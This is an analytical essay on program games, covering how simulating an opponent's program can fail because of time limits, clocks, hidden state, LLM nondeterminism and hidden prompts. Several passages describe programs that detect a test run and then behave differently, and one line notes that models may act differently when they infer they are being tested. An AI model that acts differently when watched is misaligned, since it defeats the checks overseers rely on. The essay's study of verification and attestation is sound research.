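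Trust collapses when Alice knows only the probabilities, because she can't make a credible threat. She would like to threaten to walk out on any robot that cooperates less than 95% of the time. But if she finds one that cooperates 94% of the time, trusting it is worth $12,800 on average and walking out is worth nothing. So she trusts the robot, and Bob knows in advance that she will.

In a program game, Alice can write the threat into her program. If she publishes that program first and can't replace it, Bob gets $24,000 on average from a robot that cooperates 95% of the time and nothing from a less cooperative one. Alice averages $12,000 after paying for the look. She could do better by insisting on 100% cooperation, which would give her $18,000 and Bob $20,000.

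Her program doesn't even need to know the exact probability. Suppose it runs Bob's robot n times with fresh random numbers, and trusts it only if every run returns C. The robot mustn't run Alice's program in return. If it defects with probability d, Bob's average payoff in thousands of dollars is

(1−d)ⁿ(20 + 80d).

With three runs, Bob does best by defecting one time in sixteen, for an average of about $20,600. With four runs, any defection lowers his average below $20,000, so he sends a robot that always cooperates. Even if each run costs $2,000, Alice keeps $12,000 after paying for all four.

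Four runs without a defection are very weak evidence about an unknown robot, since one that defects a third of the time would get through all four about 20% of the time. Four runs are enough here because Bob knows about the test before he chooses his robot, and because Alice's program will walk out after a single defection, even when she would still do better by trusting the robot.

A published program can also remove the danger in the password example. If the source of Alice's program shows that it will never guess a password, Bob can safely let it predict his every move. In rock-paper-scissors, however, Alice has no reason to publish a program that won't exploit its predictions, because whatever she wins, Bob loses. Bob's only protection in that game is to keep the seed hidden.

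## Time limits, clocks and programs that detect a run

So far, runs have had no time limit. A real referee has to stop slow programs eventually, and the programs may be able to read a clock. With either a time limit or a clock, your run may not show the move the opponent's program will play, even if that program uses no random numbers.

A time limit can end a run before it returns anything, even when the opponent's program is closed. A clock is more dangerous because it is an extra input, so a program that reads one isn't closed. Such a program can finish your run normally and then play a different move in the game.

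### Less time inside a run

Suppose the referee gives each program 10 seconds. If your program p runs the opponent's program q during play, the run has to fit into p's 10 seconds, along with everything else p does. So q gets less than 10 seconds in the run but the full 10 in the game. If q needs 9.9 seconds, p may run out of time before q returns its move.

Each additional run makes the time shortage worse. Two runs get at most 5 seconds each on average, and the 59 clean runs that would rule out a 5% chance of defection get 0.17 seconds each. Howard's copying program didn't have this problem, because it ran on a faster computer than its opponents.

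Running q on p before the game also avoids the shortage, since the 10-second limit doesn't apply on your own computer. But you need to know how fast the referee's computer is. If q takes 8 seconds on yours and the referee's is half as fast, q will run out of time in the game, and its move will be whatever the rules assign to a program that doesn't answer.

### Copying programs with a timeout

A time limit looks like an easy way to stop two copying programs from running each other forever:

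```
TimedCopier(opponent):
    run opponent on my_source for up to 9 seconds
    if the run returned an action: return that action
    otherwise:                     return DEFAULT
```

Suppose both players submit TimedCopier with C as the default. Program p starts q, which starts p, and so on. Each program in the chain sets a 9-second timer. The outermost program's timer starts first, so it expires first, and that program returns C. The referee's run of q ends the same way. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3.

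Now suppose one player submits this instead:

```
Staller(opponent):
    wait 9.5 seconds
    return D
```

TimedCopier stops its run of Staller after 9 seconds and cooperates. Staller has 10 seconds in the game, so it has time to return D. Staller then gets 5 and TimedCopier gets 0. Changing the default to D protects TimedCopier from Staller, but then two TimedCopiers also time out against each other and defect, so each gets 1.

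Even another TimedCopier can exploit the cooperative default. If a TimedCopier that defaults to D meets one that defaults to C, both runs time out and each program plays its own default, so the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Choosing a default is therefore another prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the original.

This changes if the timers differ, say 9 seconds for one program and 4 for the other. The 4-second program times out first, both in the game and inside the other program's run, so the 9-second program gets its default as the result and copies it. Both programs then play the default of the one with the shorter timer. A short timer with a cooperative default can therefore produce cooperation with a program that defaults to D, but a staller then has to wait only 4.5 seconds to trigger that default.

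A counter can replace the timer. Before the 2013 LessWrong tournament, one entrant suggested programs with ranks. Rank 0 is CooperateBot, and a program of rank N runs its opponent on the rank N−1 version of itself and copies the result. TitForTatBot has rank 1. The chain ends after at most N steps down, however slow the computer is. But the simulated opponent faces a lower rank than the real one does, so an opponent can exploit rank 10 by cooperating with ranks up to 9 and defecting from 10 on. This works only if its author guesses the rank exactly, because the same opponent ends up in mutual cooperation against rank 9 or lower and in mutual defection against rank 11 or higher.

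### Clocks and call depth

The simplest way to use a clock against a test run is to check the date:

```
DateReader(opponent):
    if today is before the day of the game: return C
    otherwise:                              return D
```

If you run DateReader the day before the game, it returns C but then defects in the game. A copying program would do better, because it runs DateReader on the day of the game and gets D.

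To show a different move when an opponent's program runs it during play, a program needs some sign that another program is running it. One sign can be call depth, the number of function calls that have started but not yet finished. Languages usually limit this number, to about 1,000 by default in Python. If p runs q inside the same process, p's own unfinished calls count towards the limit, so q has fewer left than when the referee calls it directly.

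```
DepthReader(opponent):
    n = how many nested calls fit before an error
    if n is lower than in the real game: return C
    otherwise:                           return D
```

The copying program runs DepthReader, gets C and cooperates, but DepthReader then defects and scores 5. The run finished quickly and returned a definite answer. More runs wouldn't help, because they would all return C.

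You could hide these signs by writing your own interpreter for q, with a fresh stack and a false clock. Commenters discussed this before the 2013 tournament. If the false clock runs a hundred times too fast, a program that checks it until 10 seconds have passed finishes in a tenth of a second. But interpreting a program is slower than running it directly, and if q interprets p in turn, the delays multiply. It is easier for the referee to choose a language in which programs can't read clocks or call depth.

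### The 2013 tournament

The 2013 LessWrong tournament, for which TitForTatBot was the sample entry, allowed nearly all of this. The 21 entries were written in Scheme, a language that makes it easy for one program to take apart or run another. Each program played every other program once, received its opponent's source as input, and had 10 seconds to return C or D. The rules banned reading files and using the network, but allowed random numbers, clocks and threads (parts of a program that run at the same time).

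A program that failed to answer got the payoff it would have got by cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. With the payoffs used here, a program that fails to answer gets 3 against a cooperator, which gets 0. Against a defector it gets 0 and the defector gets 1. The organiser wanted nobody to be able to gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail.

That works if players care only about their own points. But the entrants wanted to finish ahead of one another, and an opponent that times out against a defector gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. An entrant called Quinn took advantage of this with a program that cooperated with CooperateBots and, against everyone else, slept for 9 seconds and then defected. An opponent could run it once and still have a second left to answer, but would time out if it ran the program twice.

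Quinn reasoned that such opponents would discover the defection and defect anyway, so Quinn would lose nothing by taking a point from them. But one program that timed out against Quinn's had cooperated with another entry that defected against everybody. Without the sleep, it might have cooperated with Quinn's program too, giving Quinn the highest payoff in the game.

Quinn had also heard that opponents might delete the sleep from the program before running it. Quinn therefore made the program check whether the sleep had taken place, hoping to fool anyone who had removed it, but nobody had. Several other entrants protected themselves with a timer thread, which let their programs abandon a slow run and defect.

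The organiser's early attempt to stop programs automatically after 10 seconds let an endless loop run for about 18 seconds, so the organiser decided to watch the clock and stop slow programs by hand.

The top three programs ignored their opponents' source code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected 80% of the time and scored 39. The next two, with 38 and 36, cooperated half the time. With one round per pair, luck mattered a lot, so a commenter ran the whole tournament another 100 times, which took a day:

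| Entry | What it did | Score in 2013 | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Slept and defected, except against CooperateBots | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Ran opponents, but always defected in 2013 | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran opponents and usually copied them | 34 | 34.37 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random, half and half | 36 | 32.48 |
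| rpglover64 | Chose at random, half and half | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |

The three CooperateBots behaved identically, but their original scores differed by as much as 4 points, so the 3-point gap between first and third place in 2013 is very weak evidence of which program was better. In the reruns, the CooperateBots' scores are almost equal, and Margaret Sy's program drops to third.

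The two best programs almost always defected, and they did well because so many opponents cooperated with them anyway. Nearly all the programs that cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot. The table therefore doesn't show that running your opponent is useless. Selbram's program was a copying program with an extra check on how its opponents ran it, and selbram had expected many more copying programs and much more mutual cooperation.

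Some of the programs that ran their opponents also had bugs. One crashed whenever the opponent it was running tried to run something itself. Others mispredicted the random programs, which could cooperate in a run and defect in the game. BloodyShrimp's program ran its opponents and still finished the reruns within a point of Margaret Sy's, ahead of both programs that tossed a fair coin.

The tournament gives good reason to expect careless, random and slow opponents in similar contests. It is poor evidence about how well a single run predicts a closed program, because the top three programs weren't closed.

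### Counting instructions instead of seconds

The length of a run in seconds depends on the computer and on what else it is doing. The organiser of another contest found that the same MATLAB code took three to five times as long as usual about once in a hundred runs. A program close to the time limit might therefore finish in your run but time out in the game, even on the same machine.

An earlier LessWrong proposal limited each program to 10,000 instructions instead of a number of seconds. A built-in function would run other code for a chosen number of instructions and return whether that code had finished. A closed program would then stop at the same instruction on every computer, so you could find out beforehand whether it would finish in the game.

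In the version that somebody actually wrote, a program could detect that it had plenty of instructions left, but it could never detect that it had too few and then return C, because a program that used up its allowance stopped for good. One commenter had suggested detecting a run with a program that would ask to run a trivial program with a limit of 9,999 instructions, cooperate if the answer was that the instructions had run out, and otherwise defect. A similar test, which ran an endless loop for 1,000 instructions, worked when the program had 10,000 instructions, and used up 1,015. When the program had only 100, it ran out before it reached the line that would have acted on the result.

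This stops programs from returning a false answer, but it doesn't stop stalling. Suppose q counts to 9,900 and then defects, and p needs 200 instructions for its own work. When p runs q, q gets at most 9,800 instructions and returns no move. In the game it gets 10,000 and defects. Program p still needs a default move, which raises the same difficulty as in TimedCopier. The author of p can avoid this difficulty by running q before the game with the full 10,000 instructions.

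The MATLAB contest kept its time limit in seconds but told entrants only that it was between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds, because the organiser saw no other way to stop programs from working out whether an opponent was running them. Hiding the exact limit makes both stalling and honest runs risky, because a program that takes too long will time out in the game itself.

### Tournaments that supply a run function

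In 2014, LessWrong held a tournament in which programs could run their opponents but couldn't read their source. They played 100 rounds against each opponent, with 5 seconds per round. The three most successful programs ran their opponents to check whether they would punish defection, and cooperated with those that would. One of the two joint winners was written to run its opponents very little, so that they could run it without timing out and see whether it would cooperate.

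Nesting one time limit inside another was difficult. When a run exceeded its limit, the system sent it a signal to stop. If the run had started a second run with its own limit, the code for that inner limit could catch the signal by mistake. The outer run then carried on and returned an action when it should have reported a timeout. Because of this bug, a test program that did the opposite of whatever a run returned beat one of the sample programs by 500 points to 0.

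The betting site Manifold later held a similar contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, in which people bet on short JavaScript programs that would play each other for between 1 and 100 rounds. Each program received its opponent's source and a function for running any program on chosen inputs. The organiser would disqualify a program from the entire tournament if it ever took more than one second to answer, so a program risked elimination by running a slow opponent.

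Two entries set a 750-millisecond timer, apparently to trap anyone who ran them twice. The trap couldn't work, because JavaScript doesn't wait for such a timer and the programs returned their moves at once. Another entry could detect when an opponent was running it, because the function for running opponents left signs, such as a variable that didn't exist in the real game. If the entry found such a sign, it shut down the whole tournament, which got that opponent disqualified.

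Only 42 of the 62 submissions survived the disqualifications, most of which were for errors in the code. The winner, written by someone called Multicore, did run its opponents. It avoided detection by ignoring the supplied function and rebuilding the one that the tournament itself used to start programs. It then asked three questions about each opponent:

1. What will it do now?
2. What will it do next round if I defect in this one?
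3. What will it do in the round after that if I defect again?

The program played tit for tat if the answers were C, D and D, and otherwise defected. This let it exploit CooperateBots while cooperating with programs that would retaliate. It scored 85 points, against 80 for the runner-up, 66 for tit for tat, 57 for DefectBot and 42 for CooperateBot. A few entries cooperated only with particular opponents, which helped some programs more than others, but Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without those entries.

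Multicore's method does not work in a one-shot game, because its second and third runs give the opponent an invented history of earlier rounds in which Multicore's program defected. The program also presented itself to opponents as tit for tat, so that the two programs would not run each other endlessly. An opponent could have exploited this by playing differently against tit for tat than against Multicore's program.

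For its second tournament, Manifold supplied a new function, simulate, which took a time limit and returned nothing if the run exceeded it. The programs ran separately, so a hostile one could no longer shut everything down, but starting each program separately was slow. Multicore reported that even simple opponents regularly timed out when given 200 milliseconds, a fifth of the one second each program had to answer.

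The new scoring rule also made an opponent's timeout more valuable. If a program didn't answer, it got 0 and the other program got 3, the highest payoff in that game, whether the other program had cooperated or defected. In 2013, making a defecting opponent time out took a point from it but gained you nothing. Under the new rule, it gained you as much as exploiting a cooperator, so it was well worth writing a program that took 0.9 seconds to answer and hoping that others would run it twice.

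### Charging for time

Instead of setting a time limit, a referee can also reduce the payoffs of slow programs. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's program took and δ is slightly less than 1. With Fortnow's suggested δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², a program that takes a billion steps loses 0.1% of its payoff, and one that takes a trillion loses 63%.

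A program that never halts gets 0. If its opponent does halt, the opponent gets the best payoff its action could have earned, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating, reduced for the time it took. You therefore benefit if your opponent gets stuck. But Fortnow's programs are closed and nothing cuts a run short, so one run still shows q's move if q halts on p. A copying program would wait for Staller's D and then defect, so Staller would gain nothing against it.

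Fortnow uses this to prove a folk theorem. In equilibrium, both players submit programs that first check whether the other program's text is the agreed one. If so, they play the agreed actions; otherwise, they run the other program once and choose the reply that minimizes the opponent's payoff. A player who submits a different program therefore gets at most what they could get if the opponent always saw their move first, and gets 0 if their program never halts. The theorem also covers agreements that use a shared lottery, which the programs create by combining random strings from their source code.

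In the prisoner's dilemma the run isn't really needed, since defecting is the harshest reply to either move. It matters more in another of Fortnow's examples, where each player names a whole number. The higher number wins $100, and equal numbers win $50 each. The ordinary game has no Nash equilibrium, because there is always a higher number to name. In the program game, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the other program has the agreed text, and otherwise runs the other program and names a number one higher than its output. Both get almost $50. A player who submits a different program loses to the higher number or, if the two programs run each other forever, gets nothing. The risk of an endless run, which is a problem for two programs that copy each other's moves, therefore helps keep the players to their agreement here.

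Even when payoffs are discounted for running time, an opponent's program can be too slow to be worth running. Each player's payoff is discounted only for their own program's steps, but if your program runs the opponent's, those steps include all of the opponent's. A copying program that takes t steps to run a very slow cooperator gets 3δᵗ. With Fortnow's suggested δ, this falls below 1 after about 1.1 trillion steps. If the run would take longer than that, you would do better to defect at once, which guarantees you almost exactly 1, even though the run would reveal the opponent's move.

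## State and context that only the opponent has

An opponent's program may use information that isn't in its source code, so it can play a different move in the game from the one it returned in your run, even if it finishes quickly and ignores the clock. Its move is q(p, e), where q is the program, p is your source and e is everything else that q uses. That could include the date, files, network replies, memory of past dealings, hidden instructions and the weights of any model that q calls.

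Your run gives q(p, e′), where e′ is whatever q had to work with when you ran it. The run reveals the opponent's move if

q(p, e′) = q(p, e).

One run on your own source always reveals the move of a closed program, because outside state and context have no effect on it. Almost any opponent becomes a deterministic function if you treat files and instructions as inputs, as Cooper and colleagues do with random numbers, but you may not have those inputs.

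The two contexts e and e′ don't have to be identical, as long as they lead to the same action.

### A grudge list and a date check

Suppose every program has its author's name on the first line, and your opponent submits this:

```
GrudgeKeeper(opponent):
    name = the name on the first line of opponent
    if name is in grudges.txt: return D
    otherwise:                 return C
```

You run GrudgeKeeper on your own computer, where grudges.txt is empty, and it returns C. But you defected against this opponent last year, and your name is in the opponent's copy of the file, so GrudgeKeeper defects in the game.

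Submitting a copying program may not help. If the referee gives each player's program its own folder, your program's run of GrudgeKeeper reads the grudges.txt in your folder, not the opponent's. If that run returns C but the opponent defects in the actual game, your program cooperates and you get 0 while the opponent gets 5.

If the real list has 300 names and yours isn't one of them, your run with an empty file still gives the right answer, even though e and e′ differ. You could also run GrudgeKeeper twice, once with your name in the file and once without. The runs return D and C respectively, so you know the opponent's move depends on whether you are on the list, but you still don't know whether you are.

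A date is easier to deal with. DateReader cooperates until the day of the game and then defects, so you get a misleading C if you run it early. But you know the date of the game, so you can set your computer's clock to that day and get D from a single run. A copying program doesn't need this adjustment, because the date, unlike the grudge list, is the same for both players.

### Context you can copy

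You can often copy other context, such as a file the opponent has published, a known seed, or a model anyone can download. If you copy everything q uses exactly, one run is as good as it would be for a closed program.

Running q may change its context. For example, q might keep a list of the programs it has met, cooperate with new ones and defect against those it has met before. Your run returns C, but it also adds your program to the list. If the game uses the same list, q now defects because you ran it. You can avoid this by copying the list before the run and giving q the copy.

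### Context that changes before the game

Even an exact copy can go out of date. There is a good deal of evidence of this from blockchains, where people routinely run a program to see what it will do and then run it again for real.

A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers. Ethereum and similar blockchains also store programs, called smart contracts, and the data those programs use. Users can run a contract by sending a transaction to the network. Before you approve a transaction, your wallet software usually runs it on the current data and shows you a preview. The code and data are public, but other people's transactions may change the data before yours goes through.

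Heimbach and Babel (2026), in *EVM Workloads in the Wild*, took transactions from September 2025 and ran them again on slightly older data. They used Ethereum, which adds a block of transactions about every 12 seconds, and Base, a faster network built on top of it, which adds one about every 2 seconds. For the data entries that a transaction wrote both times, they calculated how often the two values were the same:

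| Data used for the second run | Same value on Ethereum | Same value on Base |
|---|---|---|
| From the start of the transaction's own block | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| From 5 blocks earlier | 65.3% | 50.6% |
| From 20 blocks earlier | 59.6% | 43.1% |

In the first row, only other transactions in the same block could have changed the data. So running a program seconds before the real run isn't always enough to reveal its move.

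These figures probably exaggerate the risk for an opponent that can only return C or D. A tiny change in a price counts as a different value but would rarely turn cooperation into defection. The risk also depends on what the program does. On Base, the estimated amount of computation varied with the age of the data for more than half of the transactions with financial applications, but for almost no simple transfers.

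Someone may also change the data on purpose. Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* documents a case from January 2025 in which a wallet's preview showed the user receiving a tiny payment. The attacker then changed the contract's data, and the user approved the transaction about 30 seconds later. The transaction emptied the wallet of 143.45 ether, worth about $460,000. The preview was correct for the data it used, but that data was out of date by the time the user approved.

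MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* warns that a transaction's result may differ from an ordinary preview, partly because some malicious contracts can detect the preview. MetaMask, which makes wallet software, therefore offers a stricter version in which the network cancels the transaction if the result differs from the preview, so the user loses only the network fee.

A referee could do something similar in a program game by changing your move to D whenever your run returned C but the opponent doesn't play C. But you would hardly need the run under that rule, because the referee would be copying the opponent's actual move for you. The referee would change the game less by saving all the files that the programs may use, giving both players a copy, and using the same saved files in the game.

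### When the opponent is a language model

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs in a program game could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. The opponent's program is then a prompt plus a model, so even if you can read the prompt quickly, the move also depends on the model's billions of parameters.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the opponent is a language model run this way, its move is random, and one run gives only a sample. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which in principle makes the opponent deterministic.

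In practice, the same prompt can still produce different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other 8 said "New York City".

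The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one has the higher probability.

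The server is still deterministic if you count everyone's requests as input. But for your opponent, e then includes how many strangers are using the same server at that moment. You can't copy that, and the opponent can't control it either.

*MarginGate* (2026) finds that a different batch size changed the next token for 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens across five openly available models. If the rate were 0.5% and every token carried the same independent risk, about 61% of 100-token answers would be identical. But the risk is very uneven, as the 102 identical tokens about Feynman show. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the calculated probabilities hardly vary when they are close to 0 or 1, and vary most between 0.2 and 0.8.

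One run is fairly good evidence about a model that answers C or D immediately and with near certainty, but much weaker evidence about one that is close to undecided or reasons at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in the first few tokens can lead to entirely different reasoning. The number and type of GPUs also affect the output, so a perfect copy of the opponent's model may behave differently on your hardware.

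Even if the server handles one request at a time, its earlier work can affect the answer. Servers usually save time by keeping a cache of calculations from previous requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tests the effect of this cache on models using software tools to complete 80 multi-step tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Repeated runs matched in every token with the cache off, but with it on, one model took a different course from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks, or 82.5% when its weights were compressed to four bits.

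These percentages don't measure how often a model would change its move. Each task involved about ten requests, and a single different token in any of them was enough for the task to count as changed. On school mathematics problems, the cache changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable effect on overall accuracy. Restoring the cache to its earlier state eliminated the differences between repeated runs. The cache is therefore like the grudge list in that a run with the same cache gives the same answer, but server operators generally don't report what is in it.

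Software can remove most of this variation, but inference runs slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode that is 34% slower on average. The mode also accepts a seed with each request, so you can repeat a run even if the temperature is above zero. *LLM-42* (2026) found that with a similar method, one request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every other request in its batch, and total output fell by 56%. That slowdown may be why commercial services rarely offer a deterministic mode. A referee who runs both models for a single game can easily accept the delay, but a player who rents a model from a provider may not have the option.

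### Hidden prompts, memory, tools and updates

Rounding is a smaller problem than running the model with the wrong instructions. Most deployed models receive a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation and other people usually can't see. Your opponent may show you the prompt they wrote for the game but not the system prompt. They may not know all of it themselves, because even honest providers add default system prompts and use undocumented settings (*API-TAIL*, 2026).

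Small changes to a prompt can greatly affect how much a model cooperates. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested models on a game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Every model cooperated substantially more when prompted in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. A hidden instruction to defect would presumably have a larger effect than a translation.

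A model's memory can also contain things you have never seen. In one of the set-ups in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), each model reads its instructions and replies to them before the first round. The reply stays in the model's history, but the other player never sees it. A copy built only from the messages the players exchanged would lack this reply, which the original model reads before every move. If a model searches the web for your name before choosing its move, it also depends on what the search returns that day.

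The model itself may also change. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent a single-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to each of 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers offer particular models. They found 37 likely changes. At six of the ten providers, an endpoint changed between 0.8 and 2.2 times a year on average.

At those rates, the chance of a change on any given day is about 0.2% to 0.6%. This risk is small if you run the model the day before the game, but serious if you rely on a run from six months ago. Checking that the model still has the same name doesn't help much, because a provider can change the configuration behind a dated model name and still regard it as the same model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) addresses this case.

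Chauvin and colleagues also mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An opponent whose program relied on Grok could therefore have shown you everything they knew about the program and still have been wrong about its next move.

Models may also act differently when they infer that someone is testing them.

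### Why hidden context undermines cooperation

Suppose the opponent's visible prompt leads the model to cooperate with your copying program, but a hidden line makes it defect. Your run doesn't include the hidden line, so it returns C and your program cooperates. The opponent defects and gets 5 instead of 3, with no penalty for adding the line.

If a fraction h of the opponents with this visible prompt have such a line, you get 3(1−h) on average by cooperating, which is less than the 1 you would get from mutual defection when h is above two-thirds. Everyone who cares only about points has a reason to add the line, so h may well be high. In that case, the favourable run is weak evidence, however many times you repeat it.

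Duclaux and colleagues describe such games by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs the opponent may have submitted, instead of the opponent's source. If the distribution always assigns probability 1 to the program the opponent submitted, this is an ordinary program game. If the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, the players can't respond to each other's programs, and the game reduces to the base game.

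Most hidden context falls between those extremes. For example, you might know which model the opponent uses but have read only half of its instructions. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the amount that emerged when more successful programs gradually replaced less successful ones. Some information about e is therefore worth having even if it isn't enough to predict the opponent's move exactly.

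### Whether the source you saw is the program that plays

All of this assumes that q is the program the opponent plays. If the opponent can show you one program and play another, running the first reveals nothing about the opponent's move, even if that program is closed and you know its entire context.

The simplest solution is a trusted referee who guarantees that the file you ran is the file that plays. The guarantee also covers the context if the referee supplies all of it, but not if the program fetches a prompt or calls a model from somewhere else.

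Without a referee, the opponent can publish a hash of the program. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can find a second file with the same hash. If the opponent publishes the hash first and shows you the program later, you can check that they haven't changed the file in between. But they can still run a different file in the game.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before each run, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. This helps an operator who worries about tampering, but it doesn't help you if the operator is your opponent, because the checks run inside the operator's own software.

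For that you need evidence that the opponent can't forge. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement about what ran there, which is called remote attestation. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use it to show that an AI agent's answers have passed through a published safety filter. It works as follows:

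1. The hardware records a hash of the public program f when it loads.
2. The program takes a public input x and a secret input s, and returns r = f(x, s).
3. The hardware signs a document containing the hash of f and a hash of x and r.
4. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hashes with their own.

In a program game, f is q, x is your source p, and s is the secret part of e. So the document can prove that q received p and returned C, without revealing the opponent's grudge list or hidden prompt. The check detected every change that Jin and colleagues made to the program, the document or the answer. Generating answers took 25% to 38% longer.

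But the signed document doesn't identify the secret input. The opponent could let you test q with an empty grudge list, send you a genuine document showing that it returned C, and then use the real list in the game. To prevent this, q could include a hash of its secret input in its output. If the hashes from the test and the game are the same, the opponent used the same list both times. (A short list would need random text added before hashing, or you could find its contents by hashing guesses.) You would still need the opponent to agree before the game to use that list, or you would discover the switch only afterwards.

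According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), attestation also can't convince you that secret code is trustworthy, because you need to know which code the hash stands for. And you have to trust the company that made the hardware. Jin and colleagues' agents sent their requests to an outside model. The attestation document can show which service the program called, but it can't rule out silent updates or effects from other users' requests, so you have to decide whether to trust that service.

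| Safeguard | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted referee | The file you ran is the file that plays | The file uses a prompt, list or model that the referee doesn't supply |
| Published hash | The opponent hasn't changed the file since publishing the hash | The opponent runs a different file |
| Hardware attestation | A known program received your source and returned a certain move | Its secret inputs or an outside service change |

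Attestation also makes a new version of the exact-copy program possible. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes a system in which agents send each other an attested hash of their full software configuration. If the opponent's hash matches yours, you know the opponent is running the same software as you. Two players could therefore compare programs and instructions without revealing them. As with the original exact-copy program, even the smallest difference would make the comparison fail.

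### Opponents who want to be trusted

Some opponents don't want to hide their context. Kovařík and colleagues note that if Bob wants Alice to trust him, he might make his robot easier to understand or pay part of her cost of examining it. If his interests are completely opposed to hers, he might instead make the design obscure. Kovařík and colleagues doubt that Bob could reduce her cost to zero, because even if he paid her, Alice would be tempted to examine the robot less carefully and keep some of the money.

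In the prisoner's dilemma, you can give the opponent a reason to submit a closed program, one that uses no outside information. Suppose you publish a program that cooperates only with closed programs that cooperate with it, and defects against everything else. An opponent can then get 3 with a closed program and at most 1 with one that uses a hidden file. Your program can check whether the opponent is closed by searching its source for commands that read files or use the network, which is fairly easy if the language has only a few of them. A referee can also ban outside information, as the 2013 tournament did with files and the network.

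GrudgeKeeper's author could publish the list. People who aren't on it could then run the program with the right file and safely cooperate. People who are on it would defect, so the author would lose the chance to exploit those who would otherwise have cooperated.

An opponent may also have innocent reasons for keeping its context secret. A model's memory may contain other people's private information, and companies often regard their system prompts as trade secrets. Refusing to disclose context therefore doesn't prove that an opponent plans to defect. But if the opponent could easily have submitted a closed program and chose not to, it makes sense to put less weight on what your run returned.

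An opponent can use a language model without bringing the model's context into the game by having it write a program that then plays, as in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games. The model's hidden instructions and memory may influence what it writes, but they have no further effect once the program is finished. The opponent gives up the model's ability to read your source during the game and respond with its own judgement. If the finished program is closed and halts on your source, you can find out its move by running it once.

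## What the run itself shows about whether its result holds

One run reveals the move of a closed program, so disputes over whether to trust a run are often about whether the opponent's program is closed. Sometimes you can tell by reading the source. If the source contains a command that reads a clock or draws a random number, you can still often tell whether the program is closed in your own match by recording what it reads while it runs on your source.

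### Why no general method can tell

By Rice's theorem, from 1951, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves that way. The theorem covers what programs do, not how their text looks, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it applies to whether a program's output depends on its private random numbers.

To see why, take any program M and build this one:

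```
Puzzle(opponent):
    run M
    b = next random bit
    if b is 0: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

If M halts, Puzzle's move depends on the random bit, but if M runs forever, Puzzle never reaches the bit. A method that could always detect such dependence could therefore tell whether any given M halts, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument works if Puzzle uses a clock, a file or a network reply instead of the bit.

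The theorem doesn't rule out analyzing any particular program, and it doesn't apply to a method that may answer "don't know". You can also choose a sensible move without deciding the question. The copying program cooperates with every program that always cooperates and defects against every program that always defects, by running them. But no program can both cooperate with every program that always cooperates and defect against every other program.

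If you somehow know that q halts on p whatever random bits it gets, you can find out whether its move depends on the bits. q must have a limit on how many bits it reads, since otherwise some endless sequence of bits would keep it running forever. You could then run q on p with every sequence of that length, but for 30 bits that takes more than a billion runs.

### Logging what the program reads

Suppose an interpreter executes q one instruction at a time and logs everything q gets from outside its own memory. This includes the text of p, random numbers, the time, files, network replies and any error from reaching a limit. The interpreter is deterministic, so an instruction's effect depends only on q's current state and whatever the instruction reads from outside.

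If a run of q on p halts and the log lists only p, every run of q on p under the same interpreter and limits returns the same action.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Compare the logged run with any other run of q on p:

1. Both start in the same state, with the same program, the same argument and nothing else in memory.
2. Suppose they are in the same state after n steps. Then the next instruction is the same in both.
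3. In the logged run, that instruction used only memory and p. The state determines what an instruction reads, so in the other run it also uses only memory and p, and gets the same values.
4. Both runs are therefore in the same state after n + 1 steps. They stop at the same step and return the same action.

Step 3 makes this stronger than the result for closed programs. The source of q may contain a command that reads the clock, but if the run on p never reached that command, no other run on p will.

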